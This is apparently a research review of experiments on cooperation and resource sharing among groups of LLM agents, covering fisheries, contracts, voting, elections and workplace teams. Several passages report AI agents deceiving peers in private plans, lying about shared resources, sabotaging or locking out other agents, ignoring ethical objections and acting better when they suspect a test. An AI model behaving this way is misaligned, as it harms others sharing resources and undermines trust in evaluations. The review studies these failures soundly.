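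A lone prosocial agent managed because its four neighbors were competent. It caught 10 tons in the first month, as each of them did, and its later catches stayed close to theirs. Five prosocial agents would probably also start with about 10 tons each, since their first prompts are nearly identical, so the all-prosocial groups seem to have gone wrong after the first month.

### One liar and four poor calculators

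The lone antisocial agent took 23 tons on average in the first month. In all 15 runs, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. In 82% of the months that followed a promise, it took more than it had most recently promised. In one run, an agent named Luke promised to keep to 10 tons, then planned to take 12, expecting the others to see the excess as a "minor oversight". It took 12 and apologized, then did the same thing again.

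The antisocial agent did far more damage than GovSim's greedy newcomer, which joined settled groups and never emptied a lake. Unlike the newcomer, it was there from the start, and it treated complaints as something to manage.

The reference agents could manage a full lake but couldn't recalculate a sustainable catch after a shock, which made a single overfishing agent much more dangerous. In another run, the lake had fallen to 70 tons, which could sustain catches of 7 tons each, but the five agents agreed on a limit of 15 tons each. Those catches would total 75 tons, so the lake would have been empty even if everyone had kept the agreement.

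### Beliefs or goals?

The training was about what other people are like, so the results do not compare kind agents with unkind ones. A fisher who expects everyone else to take as much as they can does better by doing the same, so beliefs alone can empty a lake. That could explain why five antisocial agents emptied the lake almost immediately.

A trust game supports this reading. The model had $10 and could send some to another player, who received triple the amount and could return a portion. When records showed that the other player had returned little in ten past exchanges, antisocial models sent 8 cents if that player was a person but $7.19 if it was a random device, whereas greed alone would have led them to send little to both.

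The lone antisocial agent's behavior is harder to explain by beliefs, because it could see that its four neighbors had taken 10 tons each and still kept overfishing and lying to them. Antisocial training also raised the model's scores for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, and made it more willing to help with malicious requests. The training documents targeted beliefs about users, but the model's character seems to have shifted too. Kumar and colleagues tried to rule out simple imitation of badly behaved AI by removing descriptions of how assistants behave from the documents. The resulting model still ruined every group it joined. Training on texts about misaligned AI did less harm, and 5 of 15 groups survived with one such agent.

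### What training adds to an instruction

An instruction is only one of the things in a prompt that can affect an agent's choices. Backmann and colleagues found that stating the moral stakes explicitly often wasn't enough when acting on them meant a lower payoff. Lu and colleagues found that describing a preference in the prompt changed GPT-4o's average choices but still fell short of what they wanted. Singh's results are the best evidence that training can work better than instructions, since the trained values mostly persisted when the prompt went against them.

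Training is also less precise than prompting. Singh's model got worse at ethics questions, Lu's moral seller undercut its competitor although nothing in the formula gave it a reason to, and training on the documents about users changed traits that the documents never mentioned. A developer can quickly delete a bad sentence from a prompt, but finding out what else a round of training has changed takes much more testing.

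In the apple games, an agent trained in the game it will later play can learn skills, such as leaving the last apple or starting to clean early, along with concern for others. This is useful in practice, but the agent's performance in that game is a poor test of its values because it may do well through skill alone. Doing well there also gives little reason to expect good behavior in an unfamiliar game.

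For language models, the evidence that prosocial training carries over to new settings comes from other small matrix games, moral stories and a pricing simulation. None of these experiments put a model trained with moral rewards in a shared fishery. A fairly simple test would run three versions in the same lake: the trained model, the untrained model with a prosocial prompt, and the untrained model with only the sustainability threshold added. If the trained model still overfished until it was told the threshold, the training would not have taught it to work out how much it could sustainably catch.

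## Agents given rules, votes and sanctions

A designer can change what agents are allowed to do, or what they earn by doing it, instead of trying to improve the agents themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues write in a workshop poster that "aligned individuals are not enough; group-level design is needed." Supporters of this approach argue that without binding rules, generous agents lose out to free-riders they can't stop, and selfish agents that reason well only free-ride more skillfully. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also points out that prosocial prompts help only where developers and users choose to use them. One GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to ruin a simulated lake it shared with four GPT-4-turbo agents.

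The experiments described so far tested this claim only weakly, because agents could avoid the institution that allowed punishment, and villagers who voted on norms still chose their own fishing effort.

### Making cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules can produce cooperation when every agent is told to maximize its own points. Six models played four one-round games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower bidder gains at the other's expense. Without added rules, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated often.

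The researchers then added one of four arrangements. Under repetition, partners had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round but saw each new partner's record. Under mediation, an agent could hand its decision to a mediator whose plan was public. Under contracts, agents agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did. The agents drafted the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which draft to use.

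A contract can make cooperating the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 3 and the other player earned nothing. Suppose a contract makes any defector pay the other player *t* points. Against a cooperator, a player then earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. Against a defector, a player earns *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because two defectors' payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if *t* is greater than 1.

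In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of competition, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Added arrangement | Average payoff | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
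| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column is the best evidence for the institutional view. Competition drove out GPT-4o when there were no added rules, because it cooperated. Once repetition, mediators or contracts were added, competition made cooperation almost universal, even though the agents were still selfish.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They also could not refuse a bad partner, which may matter a great deal. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents could cut ties to defectors and cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85.

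The contracts also operated under ideal conditions, since the program enforced them for free and the players knew every payoff in advance, but they still had to be well written. Drafts for the public goods game made cooperation the best choice 94% of the time, but in the trust game every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote drafts that did so only 50% to 67% of the time. One competent author was usually enough, because the agents voted on the drafts. Agents also needed some skill to use the rules. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to a mediator when it should have, and averaged only 0.24 under mediation.

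Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation by all agents can be stable under each of these arrangements, provided that repeated games have a high enough chance of further rounds. But it is also stable for all agents to reject the contract and defect. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents who cooperate with one another may be colluding against everyone else, as two sellers would be if they signed a contract to keep prices high.

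### Laws that agents write themselves

A good contract in these games could leave every player better off. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), however, groups sometimes needed a rule that would hurt one of their members.

Five agents shared a version of GovSim's fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each needed 7 tons of fish per round and starved if it fell short and had no savings left. The agents could write laws as short computer programs that capped catches, moved resources between accounts or removed a member from the group. The simulation tested each law on a copy of the game and showed voters the law's immediate effects. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round.

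Rehm used three lakes. The abundant lake could replace 50 tons a round, well above the 35 the group needed. The strained lake shrank until it could replace only 32.5 tons, so the group had to save some of its early surplus. The fatal lake shrank until it could replace 28 tons, enough for only four agents. Each row below covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

| Lake | Arrangement | Lasted twelve rounds with no starvation |
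|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 52.5% |
| Abundant | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Strained | No laws | 5.0% |
| Strained | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% |
| Fatal | No laws | 0% |
| Fatal | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Fatal | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Fatal | Majority vote, with a stocked treasury | 27.5% |
| Fatal | One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% |

A run in which the group expelled some of its members still counts as a success if nobody starved.

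Lawmaking seemed to help in the abundant lake, but the evidence is fairly weak. The gain of nine runs looks significant by itself (*p* = 0.035), but not after a correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.211). Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for four of the nine. Its groups emptied the lake within about three rounds without laws, but four of its five groups survived with them. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded with or without them. Its groups without laws never overfished, but on average fewer than two of the five agents avoided starvation, much like the altruistic villagers who caught too little to live on.

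In the fatal lake, extended reasoning and a treasury raised the success rate equally. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members.

With a full lake, the group fell at most 7 tons short each round, or 84 tons over the whole game, so the treasury's initial 100 tons could have fed everyone if the agents had looked after the lake. Yet 29 of the 40 groups failed, and the treasury groups overfished in 57% of rounds. Reluctance to sacrifice anyone can't explain these failures, since no one had to be sacrificed.

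It does help explain what happened without a treasury. Across the three lakes, 17% of the laws that agents proposed under ordinary voting would have immediately removed an agent named on the ballot. Only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Self-interest was part of the reason. In the fatal lake, agents without extended reasoning voted for removal laws they had written 66% of the time when the test named only other agents as victims, but 19% of the time when it named the law's author.

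Still, in the fatal lake under ordinary voting, agents who would have kept their places supported laws expelling others only 18% of the time. Refusing to expel a neighbor may reflect the concern for others that prosocial training aims for, but here it could leave everyone to starve. The only group with ordinary voting that avoided starvation had passed a law expelling four of its five members, including the law's author. Three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game.

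When one agent ruled alone, no vote was needed and every proposed removal took effect. The success rate still reached only 15%, and the improvement over voting could be due to chance. The lone rulers also enacted about 3 laws per run, compared with 11 in the groups with extended reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power.

### What changes a vote to expel someone

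To find out why removals failed, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put edited versions to a vote outside the game. When the removal would happen immediately and the ballot named the agent to be removed, 8% of votes were in favor. When it would happen only if the stock later fell to 10 tons, and the ballot named nobody, 55% were. Versions of the two laws that helped the struggling agent instead of removing it got 60% and 63%, so delay made little difference unless the law hurt someone.

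A follow-up separated the timing from the name:

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15% | 9% |
| Removal in a later crisis | 55% | 33% |

Timing affected support for a removal more than naming someone on the ballot did. Naming mattered mainly when the ballot named the voter, which reduced support for a later removal from 54% to 15%. Naming someone else reduced it only from 56% to 51%.

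Most voters noticed the removal clause. In the first test, two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed law mentioned it. When voters saw the full code instead of a summary, 80% mentioned it, and the delayed law still got 35% support, compared with 4% for the immediate one.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice affects these votes more than the agents' ethical beliefs do. But some of the gap is reasonable, because a removal that depends on the lake falling to 10 tons may never happen, and would come in an emergency if it did. A person could consistently support that rule and oppose expelling a neighbor today.

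A separate test is harder to reconcile with stable values. Agents voted on a law that removed one particular agent, and some read an extra note first. These are the results when the lake could feed only four and the law would remove the voter:

| Note added to the prompt | Voted for their own removal |
|---|---|
| Put your own survival first | 2.5% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning | 14% |
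| The removed agent will not survive long | 22.5% |
| None | 34% |
| Sacrifice for the community is a virtue | 91% |

In the summary, Rehm attributes the change from 2.5% to 91% to "a single sentence of framing", but the notes are short paragraphs that give opposite instructions. The communal note also endorses removing members and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded". Rehm accepts that this note's effect is an upper bound on what framing can do.

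When the lake could feed everyone, the communal and self-interested notes made little difference to the votes, so the agents seem to have considered whether a sacrifice would help anyone. But under every note, including those that produced nearly opposite votes, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots. The prompt largely determined how much that concern counted against their own survival, so the agents don't seem to bring a fixed altruism weight *w* to the vote.

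Reasoning had a more encouraging effect here than in the single-round public goods games. Across 1,800 matched pairs of ballots from five models, extended reasoning changed 252 votes from no to yes and 124 from yes to no. When the voter was the one facing removal, it changed 155 votes to yes and 44 to no. More reasoning made these agents more willing to vote for their own removal, mainly when fish were scarce.

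### When one agent has more power

Rehm's agents each had one vote, and Tewolde and colleagues' players each had a say in the contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that self-interested agents perform poorly in asymmetric versions of a bargaining task, where the parties are unequal.

Borah gave one agent extra power in the $120 pool described earlier. A boss moved after the other three and saw what they had taken, but had the same $30 limit as everyone else. A king also moved last and could take everything that remained. In the harshest version, the king first announced how much money was in the pool, and could lie. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

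| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, a model's survival rate fell by 53.3% with a boss, 76.7% with a king and 86.7% with a king who could lie. When Borah added five more models, the last figure was 87.3%.

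GPT-5 agents saved every pool under bosses, who had a $30 limit, and lost every pool under kings, who had no limit. The bosses took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, but the limit kept the damage small. Under kings, the subjects also took too much on 64% of their turns, compared with 8% under bosses. Subjects have little reason to leave anything in the pool if they expect the king to take it.

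Most of the kings also did badly for themselves. One GPT-4o-mini king found $78 left in the pool and took $72 "to maximise my payoff". That earned 25.5 points under the game's scoring and destroyed the pool. Taking $18 would have earned 21 points and left $60, which would have doubled back to the full $120 for the next round. A selfish king who planned ahead would have taken the smaller amount until the last round.

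All six models chose the sustainable plan over the immediate grab in at least 92% of written test questions, so the kings, like Llama-3-70B at the lake, had a skill they didn't use. Borah blames the rulers' behavior rather than poor reasoning, citing a strong correlation between how much of the remaining pool a ruler took and how soon it collapsed (*r* = −0.93). That correlation is almost true by definition, because a king who takes nearly everything ends the game, and it doesn't explain why the rulers emptied the pool.

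The titles themselves made little difference. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still destroyed every pool and GPT-4o saved every one. Kings who could lie did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by understating the pool's size so that others would take less.

### Elections

Nobody in Borah's game could replace a bad king, but in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups elect a leader every round in a GovSim fishery. In the basic version, four of the eight agents were candidates, and their prompts gave them social value orientations ranging from competitive to altruistic. Each candidate proposed a plan for the lake, the other four agents voted, and every agent saw the winning plan before fishing. The leader couldn't enforce the plan, and agents still chose their own catches.

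Across three models, groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish in total and lasted 128.6% longer than leaderless groups. The results for GPT-4o, with prompts that encouraged honesty, suggest that outcomes depended heavily on who led. "Individualist" here means concerned with one's own catch, and "competitive" means aiming to do better than the others.

| Leader | Average survival time, out of six rounds | Survival rate |
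|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 rounds | 0% |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 rounds | 0% |
| Permanent, individualist | 3.2 rounds | 40% |
| Elected | 4.5 rounds | 63% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 5.2 rounds | 80% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 rounds | 90% |

Groups that elected leaders did better on average than groups with permanent leaders, but half of the permanent leaders had selfish prompts. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups that held elections. Voting helped because agents usually elected a prosocial leader. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often got none.

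Elections are a useful safeguard when nobody knows in advance which agents are prosocial, but how well they work depends on the candidates. In one set of GPT-4o groups, three of the four candidates were selfish. Half of those groups survived when the prompts encouraged honesty, but only 10% did when the prompts allowed deception.

The comparison with leaderless groups also overstates the effect of the vote. Every group with elections had at least one candidate with a prosocial prompt, while leaderless groups had no agents with such prompts. These candidates took less fish. A leader's plan could also set a catch limit, much as the universalization sentence did. Faulkner and colleagues note, however, that in Port of Mars, the shared-settlement game, less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping the colony alive, perhaps because they were better at pressuring others to contribute.

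### What a rule can't cover

The contracts in *CoopEval* could replace good values because the games were small enough for a contract to cover every outcome. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove that when a contract can't distinguish all the future events that matter, some welfare is lost that no common mechanism can recover. They find that prosocial agents can recover it, and they create such agents with a prompt to maximize the group's welfare.

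Suppose, for example, that five fishers sign an enforceable contract that limits each of them to 10 tons a month. The limit was set for a full lake, but a disease then cuts the stock to 60 tons. Under the contract they can still take 50 tons in total, which would leave only 10 tons, and those would double to 20. A selfish fisher who expects the others to use their full allowance gains by doing the same. Fishers who cared about the group and could do the arithmetic would take 6 tons each, even though the contract didn't require it.

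Agents therefore need good values least when a rule covers the situation, a program enforces it and everyone gains by agreeing to it. Even selfish agents will often adopt such a rule if one of them can draft it. Values matter more when the contract doesn't cover the situation, when someone must give something up for the rule to pass, or when nothing limits what the agent in charge can do. The fishers could amend their contract after the disease, but under majority rule three of them would have to vote to cut their own catches.

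## Human groups, workplace tasks and the limits of simulation

Developers use groups of agents to write software, do research and answer customers' questions, but the experiments so far mostly use games with imaginary fish or coins. These experiments are useful evidence about deployed agents only if similar behavior appears when the group is larger, the task is less like a game or the resource is real. Comparing agents with people in such games also helps, since a failure that people share may not be specific to language models.

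### How people compare

People also overuse shared resources in the laboratory, though less when they can talk. In a common design, each person divides tokens between a market with a fixed return and another where each investment lowers the average return for everyone. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom adds that talking raises joint earnings, which standard game theory doesn't predict. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied talk alone, punishment alone, and one conversation followed by chances to punish. They conclude that groups can often make credible commitments without an outside authority.

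A later experiment by Ostrom and other colleagues looks more like GovSim. According to Reason, five people collected tokens from a shared computer grid in six four-minute sessions, and talking made a big difference there too.

By this standard, GPT-4o's fishing groups behaved partly like human groups. Those that could not talk overfished more often than those that could, but they never exhausted the fish stock. Only the direction of the effect is comparable with the human results, because Piatti and colleagues tested no people and the payoffs were different.

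In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison by having models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the same rules as an earlier human experiment. The game ran on two networks, a grid of 625 players with four neighbors each and a network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbors each. Two neighbors who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

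The researchers tried nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates. For the full comparison, they kept the one closest to the human average on the grid, a version of Meta's Llama 4, so some of the agreement below comes from that choice. The spread is the standard deviation across players, in percentage points.

| Network | People: average cooperation | People: spread | Llama 4: average cooperation | Llama 4: spread |
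|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbors throughout | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven, same neighbors throughout | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, neighbors reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, neighbors reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The average cooperation rates of the people and the agents differed by 4 to 9 points, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then leveled off. But the agents varied much less than the people did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbors. Even there, simulated players that cooperated at random, at the average human rate, matched the human spread better than Llama 4 did.

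The agents also responded to their neighbors differently than people did. People tended to cooperate more when more of their neighbors had just cooperated. On the fixed grid, agents that had just defected tended to cooperate less when more of their neighbors had cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players improved some of the matches but didn't fix this.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to use agents to predict the effect of a new rule. A model can roughly match people's average level of cooperation and still be wrong about whether a change will raise or lower it. On the uneven network, people cooperated less when their neighbors kept changing, while the agents cooperated more.

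### From five agents to hundreds

GovSim's groups have five members, but a popular assistant could act for thousands of users who share a resource. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built groups of up to 256 by asking models for strategies instead of individual moves. A model wrote a strategy in plain language and turned it into a short program, which played all 20 rounds. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy, and others used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" to ask for a collective one. The researchers collected 512 strategies of each kind, for each of three games, from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Players couldn't talk and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

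One game was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. By the earlier formula, the altruism weight a player needs to contribute rises from 0.33 in a group of four to 0.49 in a group of 64.

In another game, a disaster occurred unless at least half the group contributed 1 point each. If the group prevented it, everyone received 2 points. Contributions beyond the required half were wasted, so a well-meaning player had to predict what the others would do, as at the lake.

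The last was a common-pool resource. If everyone took a modest share, half the stock remained and grew back to full, but if everyone took a double share, nothing remained. Group size changes the temptation to take more here too. If one player takes a double share once from a full stock while everyone else takes a modest one, smaller harvests later cancel about a third of that player's gain in a group of four, but under 2% in a group of 64.

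Prosocial instructions didn't always protect the resource in large groups. When all the strategies were collective, Claude and GPT groups managed it well at all sizes. Gemini groups did well with four members, but with 64 they reached only 50% on a welfare scale that runs from the lowest possible group total (0%) to the highest (100%). Yet in the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies kept welfare high, while GPT's brought it close to the minimum. The same word in a prompt can evidently lead different models to produce quite different strategies.

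Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others who were earning more. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 rounds of copying:

| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
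| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Small groups probably do better because some of them contain only cooperative members, and their success attracts imitators. If half of all users are cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but a group of 64 almost never will be. Tewolde and colleagues found that competition favored cooperation once games were repeated, but their players met in pairs or threes. In a group of 64, a player who stops cooperating to punish one free-rider also hurts the other 62 members.

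The programs had only two possible actions and couldn't be revised during a game, and the results depended on how strongly users favored higher earners. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. They also suggest that cooperation in a group of five may be weak evidence of how a large group would behave.

### Teams that serve a client

Agents in a workplace usually share a goal, so a team may cooperate well and still harm people outside it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. In ten, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these on cases in which US agencies had penalized companies, such as a lender that raised profits through discrimination. The other two were software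 tasks. One involved a news recommender for which false stories drew more views, and the other a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

A language model graded each consultancy proposal's business value on a consulting-competition rubric and its ethics on principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured views against the share of false stories, and cost against missed sepsis cases. All scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows the average difference between a team and a single agent running on the same model.

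| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more consultancy requests than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out refusals, 78% of Opus 4.1's ethics gap remained. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also gave the teams lower scores, 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

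The teams' messages suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Some agents with broader roles did object, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them, so their concern for outsiders had little effect on the result. Measures of cooperation within the group would not detect this problem.

The effect nearly vanished on two of the three kinds of task with Opus 4.5, and Shen and colleagues found no general gap for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. An earlier version of the paper's title had "are" instead of "can be", and the newer wording fits the results better. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses this study to argue that good behavior in individuals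 doesn't guarantee good behavior in groups, but concedes that no such study has shown that its individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

### Agents that share real resources

Observations from ordinary use are scarcer. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started eleven copies of the coding agent Claude Code on a single access key for Anthropic's models (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three crashed with connection errors, and their work was wasted. The researchers say the service could have handled all eleven in sequence, and that starting them five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes. They built a scheduler that reduced such failures, but they tested it mainly with scripts standing in for the agents, so the tests provide little evidence about how models behave.

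Agents on one computer often run in containers, which are isolated workspaces, and *ToolSched* (2026) points out that an agent in one container is unaware of the others by default. This lack of awareness, rather than greed or bad arithmetic, explains the crashes. No prosocial instruction can fix it by itself, since an agent can't hold back for neighbors it doesn't know about.

Some digital resources also don't reward restraint the way the lake did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team whose pool of credits for paid software services resets every day. Unused credits add nothing to the next day's pool, so a selfish agent has no long-term reason to save any. Success in a fishery may therefore be weak evidence of how well agents would share a daily budget.

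Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In another of the company's experiments, three copies of a model shared a server, and each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, so capability wasn't purely a benefit.

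These were still experiments, but Willis and colleagues mention a case outside the laboratory, in which programs collecting AI training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some offline. This damaged a shared resource, but people may have set the programs' pace, in which case the damage isn't evidence about a language model's choices.

Many deployed agent teams also avoid open-ended negotiation. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that developers often give each agent a fixed role. A simulation in which five equals share a lake is a poor model of such a team, though it may be a better model of agents with different owners.

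### Objections to the simulations

Models may recognize a famous game and recall the textbook answer, a possibility already raised for reasoning models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make recognition less likely, but models can still recognize a game from its payoffs. Newer models may also have been trained on text about GovSim, whose paper dates from 2024. But familiarity is not enough for success. Agents running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in 2026, still depleted the lake in about half the year when they couldn't talk. Agents also failed with the job queue and the shared server, which are much less like textbook games.

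Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the factor a researcher wants to test. Telling fishers that their relationships were neutral lowered most groups' scores, as described earlier. Researchers can reduce this problem by using several wordings. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude, and synonyms for the same attitude nearly always produced similar strategies. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found consistent results when they gave the agents different personal backgrounds. A large effect that persists across such changes is more trustworthy than a ranking of models based on a single prompt.

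Many early results rest on five runs. If a group saves the lake in all five, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true survival rate goes as low as about 48%. Later experiments are often larger, with 50 runs per scenario in Yuan and colleagues' fishery and 120 per model in Anthropic's server conflict. More runs give a more precise estimate for one model and prompt, but they don't show whether the result holds for others.

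Most groups consist of copies of one model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all defected at the same time even though they could talk. Agents from different companies would probably vary more, but copies are common in practice, as with the eleven coding agents, so the simulations are partly realistic in this respect. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one copy's misbehavior makes similar misbehavior by others more likely. In a 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face, some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

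A model may also realize that it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. If models behave better when they suspect a test, good results in simulations are less trustworthy than bad ones. Models could also behave worse in a simulation, because a model that knows the fish are imaginary may see no harm in taking them all. Realistic tasks help with this second problem, but a model may still suspect a test and behave better because of it.

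An agent told to maximize its own income may overfish because it is following instructions, so a large catch is weak evidence of its values. This is less of a problem for predicting what deployed agents will do, since they will also have instructions from their owners. Obedience alone also can't explain every collapse, because a selfish agent often earns more by protecting the resource.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested this with an electricity reserve shared by four copies of the same model. Each copy was told to keep its own power supply going, and the copies couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, but drew it down too far when demand exceeded that rate by 10% or 20%. In the 20% case, early requests averaged 1.21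 times the maximum refill rate, so the agents seem to have asked for roughly all they needed.

The researchers also calculated that four selfish users would sustain the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents were instructed to be selfish but served their own interests badly, although they may have read "continuity" as a reason to put immediate needs first.
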